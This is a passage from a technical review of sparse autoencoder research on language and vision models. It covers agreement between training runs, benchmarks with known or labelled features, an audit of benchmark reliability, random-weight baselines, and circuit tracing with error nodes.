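where the rows of $C$ are the centres, each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows a small departure from the resulting mixture. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity of matched latents was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and reconstruction was almost as good.

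Brzozowski and Chung object that the runs started from the same dictionary, because every run used the same centres and $W$ began as the identity matrix. To separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the shared starting point, they trained an ordinary TopK dictionary from the same centres. The table gives explained variance and the average cosine distance between matched latents, where lower means more similar.

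| Method | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced more agreement than the archetypal method, so the agreement didn't require the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal dictionaries on Pythia from random starts, and found that the constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest match in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK.

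They also found that cosine similarity can make unrelated latents look alike. It depends on angles from the origin, so if the activations have a large average, all the cluster centres point partly towards it. On Pythia, the mean similarity between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to almost zero after they subtracted the average activation.

These tests cover one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with no search over settings. They also don't undermine Fel and colleagues' other results. For example, in images assembled from several objects, latents in archetypal dictionaries identified the individual objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with about 82% for TopK. But the main evidence that the constraint makes independent runs converge no longer holds.

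Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL, which drops the encoder and solves for each code separately, from a different seed in each run. Across four vision and language models, matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and the activity of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78. They report that these scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competitor on each measure. The method's main advantage is therefore that latent activity also agrees across runs, not only decoder directions.

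The ConSDL experiments also show that duplicates can inflate agreement between runs. On the image model CLIP, a version of ConSDL without the term that penalises similar latents had a directional similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. In artificial data with known features, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered those features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. This supports using agreement as a guide to how well a method recovers features, at least where each feature is a single direction.

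Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from several runs without changing the training method. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often, and trained this new dictionary for about 2 million more tokens. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. The average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and the best single latents became slightly better at detecting labelled concepts, but results were slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept by editing latents. A modest number of runs was enough, though each takes as much compute as training a normal dictionary. During the extra training, some of the chosen latents drifted towards directions that rarely recurred in other runs, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

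## How can dictionary quality be measured when the true features are unknown?

Agreement between training runs is a limited check on a dictionary, because independent runs can make the same mistake. A better check would compare the latents with the model's true features, but those are unknown. Researchers therefore use substitutes: artificial activations built from known features, games whose rules determine the right answers, text that people have labelled, and dictionaries with deliberately random parts.

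### Artificial activations

*SynthSAEBench*, mentioned earlier for its dead latents, builds activations from 16,384 features whose directions are random vectors in 768 dimensions. An activation is

$$h=b+\sum_i s_i\,c_i\,f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $s_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, $c_i$ is its randomly varying strength, and $b$ is a constant offset. Some features are hundreds of times as common as others. About two-thirds belong to trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. An average activation contains 34 features. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

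Since the features are known, one can score directions and activity separately. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, and averages the similarity of the $m$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1m\sum_{(i,j)}|\cos(d_j,f_i)| .$$

The other score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. The score is $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present and $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active.

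The absorption example shows why both are necessary. The parent latent's direction matches the parent feature's exactly, so their cosine similarity is 1. But the feature occurs on 50% of inputs, and the latent is active on only 30%, all of which contain the feature. Precision is therefore $P=1$, recall is $R=0.6$, and $F_1=0.75$.

Matryoshka dictionaries had the best MCC and the best $F_1$, about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions made their directions overlap more. Matching pursuit then explained more of the variance, while the other methods explained less, but its MCC and $F_1$ fell. It was evidently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the reconstruction error. This supports the worry that led Bricken and colleagues to keep their encoder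 weak.

Ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations with the true labels reached an average $F_1$ of 0.974, so the activations contained the information that the dictionaries missed. But part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as features must omit most of the features, and hedging then mixes some of the omitted ones into its latents.

TopK did better than Matryoshka in other experiments on artificial data. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues described at the start, TopK recovered far more features than the other three methods, including Matryoshka. The team then trained autoencoders with the same four methods on data from *SynthSAEBench*. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka was still last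 at an L0 of 100.

The original *SynthSAEBench* experiments ranked Matryoshka above both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but did not include TopK. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different training settings, and the *SynthSAEBench* team had modified Matryoshka training to revive more dead latents. Nobody has established which of these differences reversed the order, so neither ranking is yet a good reason to choose a method.

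Failure on artificial data is more informative than success. The artificial activations are sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so a method that can't recover the features there is unlikely to recover them in a language model. Success is weaker evidence because the data is built on guesses about how many features a real model has, how common they are and how they are related. Real models may also have features that aren't single directions.

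### Chess and Othello

A network trained on board games learns its own representations, but researchers can compare them with known facts about the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello moves. The rules determine the position after every move, so a researcher can check whether a latent tracks a property such as "there is a knight on f3".

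Shi and colleagues describe the study's two scores. Coverage measures how well a single latent can detect each property. Board reconstruction selects the latents that correctly indicate a property at least 95% of the time they are active, then uses them to rebuild positions from new games.

| Chess | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries for a transformer with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
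| Linear probes on the trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries had clearly captured some of what the transformer had learned, but they missed much of what a supervised probe could detect. The scores also showed that dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered board properties better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked the same on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity.

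Even with known answers, a score can be misleading. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, dictionaries still reached 0.52 on board reconstruction. Pieces often stay on their starting squares, so one can guess much of a position without following the game. Excluding such pieces lowered the score to 0.01. Low scores can also be misleading. For 6 of 15 strategic concepts, even linear probes had an $F_1$ below 0.95, and the dictionaries did worst on the same six, possibly because the transformer represents those concepts poorly.

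### Proxy tests on language models

For general language models, most comparisons now use the tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using seven methods, three widths and six target values of L0, and scored them on eight tests.

| Test | Procedure | Meaning of a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the model on reconstructed activations | The model predicts text nearly as well as before |
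| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent and predict its activity | The description fits the latent |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on one or a few latents | Those latents detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | Compare first-letter latents with a probe | General latents seldom have gaps |
| RAVEL | Copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model changes the country but not the language |
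| Unlearning | Force latents for hazardous biology to negative values | The model loses that knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Delete the latents for a misleading cue | A biased classifier improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Delete the latents for one class | Only that class's classifier gets worse |

In automated interpretability, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads texts on which a latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description. In a second call, the model gets the description and 14 unmarked texts: two on which the latent is most active, two drawn with a preference for strong activity, and ten chosen at random. It predicts which ones activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents.

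If none of the ten random texts activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71. The 0.84 that a Gemma Scope dictionary typically gets is therefore less impressive than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 active and 50 inactive texts per latent, so the same judge would score 0.5 in their version, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

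The test also considers only when a latent is active, so a latent can have an excellent description even if the model never uses the direction it adds. Narrow latents can score better, since a latent for one word is easier to describe than one for a broad grammatical role.

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. The researchers average each latent's value over the tokens of a text and compute

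$$\Delta_i=\mathbb E[\bar z_i\mid \text{concept present}]-\mathbb E[\bar z_i\mid \text{concept absent}],$$

where $\bar z_i$ is that average. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences, train a logistic regression on them, and report its accuracy on new texts. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. With $k=1$, it asks whether the dictionary has a single latent for the concept. A low score may mean that the dictionary has split or absorbed the concept, but it may also mean that the model doesn't divide the world the way the labels do.

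Spurious correlation removal needs a classifier with a known bias. Suppose it learns to recognise professions from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It can succeed by reading gender alone. The researchers delete the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced text:

$$\mathrm{SCR}_N=\frac{A_N-A_0}{A^*-A_0} .$$

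$A_0$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $A_N$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A^*$ the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias.

No method came first on all eight tests. For dictionaries of 65,000 latents with an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka came first on five tests, although TopK and BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better. ReLU dictionaries were worst at preserving predictions, yet at an L0 above 200 they were the best at single-latent probing. Widening the dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every method. It also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

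The best L0 also differs between tests. Lower values often help interpretability, while scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were highest at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the tests into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also found that Matryoshka's lead on spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M. They suspect that such a small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

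### How reliable are these scores?

The tests were in wide use before anyone checked them systematically. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them, leaving out the absorption and unlearning tests but adding a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. Chanin also co-wrote both benchmarks and helped design the artificial data that the audit uses for its checks against known features.

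One part of the audit scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Since the dictionary didn't change, any variation came from the test. If a single evaluation has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. With $\sigma$ estimated as $s$ from only five evaluations, the usual 95% threshold is

$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s .$$

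A smaller gap between two dictionaries, each scored once, could easily be noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
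| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

These thresholds cover only the noise of the test, and training adds more. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, with three runs of each, and found that only 7 of 34 scores varied more between variants than chance would explain. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the others were two versions of the 113-dataset probing test and the overall RAVEL score. On nine scores, including single-latent probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs, so with only one run per variant, the apparent winner would have depended on the seed.

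The tests agreed moderately when the dictionaries were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between scores. The average was 0.08 among the four similar Matryoshka variants, and most proposals for better training make similarly small changes.

Chanin rebuilt three of the tests for *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data and applied them to 35 trained dictionaries to check whether the scores track recovery of the true features. He also included a perfect dictionary, whose latents are the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right values.

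Spurious correlation removal performed poorly. With ten latents deleted, the audit's default, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Among the trained dictionaries, the score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with MCC at that setting, but −0.64 when 500 latents were deleted, meaning that better dictionaries then tended to score worse. On Gemma's activations, the default score fell as training progressed for both BatchTopK dictionaries, even though their reconstructions improved.

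Targeted probe perturbation has a different fault. At its default setting, its score had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03), and with 50 or more latents deleted, the score fell during training on all four dictionaries tested. Chanin recommends using neither score. Matryoshka came first on five tests, including these two, so the case for it is weaker than it seemed. It still leads on absorption and RAVEL, as Shi and colleagues point out, but nobody has measured how noisy the absorption score is.

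Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 for features the dictionary could capture when the classifier used 16 latents. But with that many latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score could therefore identify poor dictionaries but barely distinguish decent ones from good ones. Chanin could not run automated interpretability or RAVEL on artificial data, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. He still recommends reporting both because their scores are repeatable and improve with training.

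Reconstruction error separated methods far more clearly than any of the other scores, but it is a poor guide to feature recovery.

Chanin also damaged a Gemma Scope dictionary on purpose. In one version he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent added the wrong vector when active. Sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857 and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. In another version he randomized all the weights and set the threshold to keep the same L0. Every score fell. Sparse probing dropped to 0.744 and automated interpretability to 0.694, which is close to the 0.71 expected from a judge that always answers "inactive".

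### Dictionaries with random parts

A fully random dictionary is a weak baseline. Korznikov and colleagues used a stronger one, keeping part of the dictionary random while the rest trains normally. They did so after seeing a JumpReLU run reach an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If good scores require learned directions, dictionaries without them should score much worse.

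The first baseline, the frozen decoder, keeps its random directions fixed and trains only the encoder. The second, the frozen encoder, keeps random encoder directions fixed and trains the thresholds and the decoder. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

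| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, with the baseline's score first. No single baseline achieves all three of these scores. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

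The shuffling experiment also makes the frozen decoder's success at probing less surprising. Probing depends only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and this baseline has a trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for such tests, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, on the version of the test where chance is 0.5.

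The soft-frozen decoder is the most troubling case for causal editing, but its constraint is looser than it sounds. The team calculates that a direction chosen in advance has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any latent. A latent can still be useful without reaching the feature's direction. If $w$ is its random starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the latent may learn

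$$d=0.8\,w+0.6\,f ,$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $w$, and 0.6 is enormous compared with the similarity of random vectors. Soft-frozen latents can therefore learn a good deal about the model's features.

This doesn't explain everything. The team also raised the required similarity to 0.95, at which a latent that matches one feature can have a similarity of at most about 0.31 to a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the causal editing score was still 0.68.

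Fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across three layers and two models, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs per group, a gap that isn't significant is weak evidence that two methods are equal. At the other two layers, causal editing scores were close to 0.5 for almost every dictionary, trained or not, so the test could barely distinguish between them. In a causal test on a known circuit, which Shi and colleagues attribute to Makelov and colleagues, a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

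The baselines therefore show that an interpretability score near 0.9, or a causal editing score near 0.7, is weak evidence that the decoder directions are the model's features. They do not show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests. It is also doubtful that TopK's advantage on artificial data carries over to real models, since frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive on Gemma as frozen versions of the other methods.

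A different control randomises the language model's weights and trains the dictionary normally. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found apparently interpretable latents in untrained transformers. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so latents can respond to particular words or spellings without any learned computation. In the chess study, even castling rights, which depend on earlier moves, could be read from a random network with a score of 0.89, because they correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript.

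Comparing a trained model with a random one works best when the test concerns something that only a trained model would represent. Board reconstruction fell from 0.85 with a trained transformer to 0.01 with a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement between runs also distinguishes a random GPT-2 from a trained one. Targeted probe perturbation, however, gave higher scores for a random model than for a trained one. Shi and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators warn against reading much into this, because each score is relative to the accuracy of that model's own classifiers.

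### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEs have often done poorly in tests of practical usefulness. Shi and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The latent-based classifiers did worse on average when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data, though they did better on some datasets. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs were uncompetitive for steering a model's output and that prompting and simple differences between average activations worked better. These results remove one of the easier arguments that SAEs describe models well, though an SAE that is a poor tool for classification may still do so.

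### What should support a claim that one method is better?

A comparison should begin with dictionaries of equal width, trained on the same data, at several values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend a range of 20 to 200, since many scores depend so strongly on L0 that a method can appear better only because its dictionary is less sparse.

Each method also needs several training runs, and the gap between methods should be large compared with the spread between runs. Three runs is a low minimum, but it is practical for small studies, since Chanin's Matryoshka dictionaries took about three hours each on a single GPU. Naihin and Stambler's new encoder score meets this standard. Averaged over three runs, it improved single-latent probing by 0.14, several times the smallest reliable difference in the audit for either version of the probing test. A gain of 0.02 from one run of each method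 would be almost no evidence of a real improvement.

A comparison should include at least one intervention on the model, such as RAVEL, because probing and automated interpretability ignore the decoder. The intervention should be at a layer where the test can tell good dictionaries from bad ones. The 113-dataset version of probing is the most dependable of the encoder tests. If the new method is supposed to reduce absorption, the comparison should also include the absorption score, with repeated evaluations to measure its noise.

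Korznikov and colleagues ask researchers to train their three frozen baselines alongside any new method, with identical data and settings, and to report the gap on each score. The frozen encoder is the most useful baseline for probing and interpretability, and the two frozen decoder baselines are the most useful for causal editing. A claim that a method recovers more of a model's features, rather than just scoring better on labelled concepts, also needs a test with known features. That test should use more than one kind of artificial data, because the ranking of methods changed between teams even on the same artificial data. It should also report the recovery of feature directions and feature activity separately, along with the full training settings.

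## How is a circuit traced through autoencoder features, and what does reconstruction error hide?

Most tests of dictionary quality measure latents one at a time or in small groups. A circuit also specifies how latents affect one another in producing an output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used method for tracing such circuits through SAEs. The method keeps the reconstruction error in the circuit as error nodes, and much of the debate about it concerns those nodes.

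### Putting the dictionaries into the model

An SAE splits an activation exactly into its latents and an error:

$$h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h-\hat h .$$

Marks and colleagues replace the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer with this sum. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output stays the same, but researchers can edit each latent and the error vector $\varepsilon$ as separate variables. The nodes of the circuit are the latents and error vectors at particular token positions.

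The researcher then chooses a task and a number $g$ that measures the model's behaviour on it. For subject-verb agreement, the task consists of pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $g$ is $\log P(\text{are})-\log P(\text{is})$. The texts in a pair differ only in grammatical number, so a latent with the same value in both has an estimated effect of zero on $g$.

### Estimating the effect of each node

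Call one text clean and the other the patch. The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $g$ when the model runs on the clean text with that node set to its value from the patch text:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a)=g\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=a_{\mathrm{patch}})\big)-g(x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per node, which is too slow for dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in the node by the slope of $g$ at the clean value:

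$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{atp}}(a)=\nabla_a g\big|_{a_{\mathrm{clean}}}\,(a_{\mathrm{patch}}-a_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the node's two values. For example, if $g=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-0.7)$ and the node's activation $a$ goes from 0 to 1.4, the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the true effect is 2.1.

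Integrated gradients averages the slope over $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}(a)=\frac1N\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a g\big|_{\alpha a_{\mathrm{clean}}+(1-\alpha)a_{\mathrm{patch}}}\,(a_{\mathrm{patch}}-a_{\mathrm{clean}}),\qquad \alpha\in\Big\{0,\tfrac1N,\dots,\tfrac{N-1}N\Big\}.$$

With $N=10$, the slope in the example is 3 at five points and zero at the other five. The average slope is 1.5, and multiplying it by 1.4 gives the correct 2.1. Marks and colleagues also used ten points. They found that attribution patching was usually accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. The extra computation grows with $N$ and with the depth of the model, because nodes that depend on one another need separate passes.

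Some tasks have no natural pairs of texts. The method then sets each node to zero instead of to a patch value.

### Edges, with a worked example

An edge from $u$ to $d$ measures how much $u$ affects $g$ by way of $d$. If $u$ affects $d$ only directly, the estimate is the product of the two slopes and the change in $u$. But in a transformer $u$ may also reach $d$ through an intermediate node $v$, for instance when a residual-stream latent passes through an MLP on its way to the next layer. Marks and colleagues subtract those detours:

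$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u\to d)=\nabla_d g\,\Big(\nabla_u d-\sum_v \nabla_v d\,\nabla_u v\Big)\,(u_{\mathrm{patch}}-u_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Take three latents: $u$ for a plural subject, $v$ for the end of a clause about a plural subject, and $d$ for a plural verb. Let

$$v=0.5\,u,\qquad d=0.3\,u+0.8\,v,\qquad g=3d-2 .$$

In the singular (clean) sentence, $u=0$, so $v=0$, $d=0$ and $g=-2$. In the plural (patch) sentence, $u=2$, so $v=1$, $d=1.4$ and $g=2.2$. The total slope of $d$ with respect to $u$ is $0.3+0.8\times0.5=0.7$.

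| | Calculation | Effect on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Node $u$ | $3\times0.7\times2$ | 4.2 |
| Node $v$ | $3\times0.8\times1$ | 2.4 |
| Node $d$ | $3\times1.4$ | 4.2 |
| Edge $u\to v$ | $3\times0.8\times0.5\times2$ | 2.4 |
| Edge $v\to d$ | $3\times0.8\times1$ | 2.4 |
| Edge $u\to d$, uncorrected | $3\times0.7\times2$ | 4.2 |
| Edge $u\to d$, corrected | $3\times(0.7-0.8\times0.5)\times2$ | 1.8 |

After the correction, the total effect of 4.2 divides into 1.8 along the direct edge and 2.4 through $v$. Without the correction, the graph would count the 2.4 twice. The three nodes lie on the same paths, so their effects, which add up to 10.8, are not shares of the total.

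The last step is to average the effects over many pairs and keep only the nodes and edges whose absolute effects exceed chosen thresholds. With a node threshold of 3, the circuit in the example would consist of $u$ and $d$ and leave out $v$.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To score a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues replace every node outside it with that node's average value over the dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. Faithfulness is

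$$F(C)=\frac{g(C)-g(\varnothing)}{g(M)-g(\varnothing)},$$

where $g(C)$ is the average of $g$ with only the circuit intact, $g(M)$ is the full model's average, and $g(\varnothing)$ is the average when every node has its mean value. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's performance on the task.

Suppose half the sentences in the example are singular and half plural, so $v$ averages 0.5 and $d$ averages 0.7. On the plural sentence, the full model gives 2.2 and the empty circuit gives 0.1. The circuit of $u$ and $d$ gives $d=0.3\times2+0.8\times0.5=1$ and therefore $g=1$. Its faithfulness is $0.9/2.1$, or 0.43, because it omits the path through $v$.

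Completeness measures the faithfulness of the rest of the model after the circuit's nodes are ablated, so the ideal score is 0. Ablating $u$ and $d$ fixes $d$ at its average, which gives a score of 0 even though the circuit accounts for less than half of the effect. Any circuit that contains a bottleneck near the output will score well on completeness, so the score is most informative when faithfulness is also high.

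### Agreement between subject and verb

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence, from simple ones ("The parents") to ones in which another noun comes between subject and verb ("The athlete that the managers like"). On Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The team scored the circuits on sentences it had not used to find them. It scored only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words and the two sets of sentences used different words.

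The comparison with neurons gives the dictionaries an advantage, as the team acknowledges, because the 100 nodes include error nodes. An error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, whereas a neuron is one number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later reported that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the behaviour on the same benchmark.

Latents were easier to understand than neurons, however. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the interpretability of important latents from an agreement circuit at 62 on average, random latents at 53 and important neurons at 30. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so their ratings may not be typical.

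The circuits that the team labelled by hand were much less faithful. For sentences with a relative clause, the team chose thresholds that kept the number of nodes manageable. This left circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. The Pythia circuit is nearly as large as the 100-node circuits that explained most of the behaviour. However, the results for the 100-node circuits are averages over all four kinds of sentence, and agreement across a relative clause may need more nodes than the others.

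The labelled circuits have two paths. In one, early latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, latents that detect phrase boundaries help carry this information to the end of the relative clause. Gemma also has latents that track the number of the main noun throughout a noun phrase. The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its latents with the relative-clause circuit, so the model seems to handle both similarly. This account of the mechanism is plausible, but the circuits behind it reproduce only about a fifth of the behaviour.

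### What happens without the error nodes

Removing the error nodes from the residual stream lowers faithfulness sharply, and it stays well below 1 no matter how many latents the circuit includes. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP outputs lowers faithfulness less. This is consistent with the Gemma Scope finding that reconstructing the residual stream harms a model's predictions most.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, examined error nodes in Gemma-2-2B's relative-clause circuit. When the team ablated the residual-stream error nodes at the last word of the sentence, in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 latents in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal values while keeping the error nodes ablated, and faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the variant of the experiment.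 The error nodes evidently matter largely because they help produce readable latents in later layers.

There are several possible explanations of what the error nodes contain:

- They may contain ordinary features that the dictionaries missed.
- They may contain a feature that the model builds up over several layers, and that an SAE recognises only when it is complete. The team began with this hypothesis and tried to test it with a crosscoder, a dictionary shared between layers, but too many of its latents died.
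- They may carry no information that matters, if later layers simply work badly on the unusual activations that bare reconstructions produce. However, patching in error nodes from the sentence with the opposite number shifts the model towards the other verb form, so the nodes do seem to carry information about number.

The same report also shows how an average can hide failures. A circuit with about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83. On some prompts the model barely preferred either verb, so the denominator was close to zero and the ratio became extreme. When the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, the mean fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. The definition by Marks and colleagues averages $g$ before dividing, so near-zero denominators should distort it less,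 but it would not reveal this split either.

Error nodes also distort comparisons between dictionaries. If an SAE's reconstruction were always zero, its error node would contain the entire activation, so a circuit with just one error node at each place would be perfectly faithful. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* makes the general point that a worse dictionary can need fewer nodes for the same faithfulness, because more of the information moves into the error. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the dictionaries were better. Reporting that share alongside faithfulness would expose this distortion.

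### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error and split the error into the part that this map predicts and the rest:

$$B^*=\arg\min_B\,\mathbb E\,\|Bh-\varepsilon\|_2^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\underbrace{B^*h}_{\text{linear}}+\underbrace{(\varepsilon-B^*h)}_{\text{nonlinear}} .$$

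If the dictionary lacks some features, the reconstruction error should contain their directions, and a linear map can predict much of that error from the activation. Errors that depend on which latents are active are harder to predict linearly.

The linear map explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95% of its variance. Shrinkage does not account for these results. If the map were only undoing shrinkage, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5.

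| | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary at the same L0 (middle layers) | Shrinks | Stays roughly constant |
| Better codes from the same dictionary | Shrinks slightly | Barely changes |
| Variance that a new SAE trained on it leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Harm to the model's predictions | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

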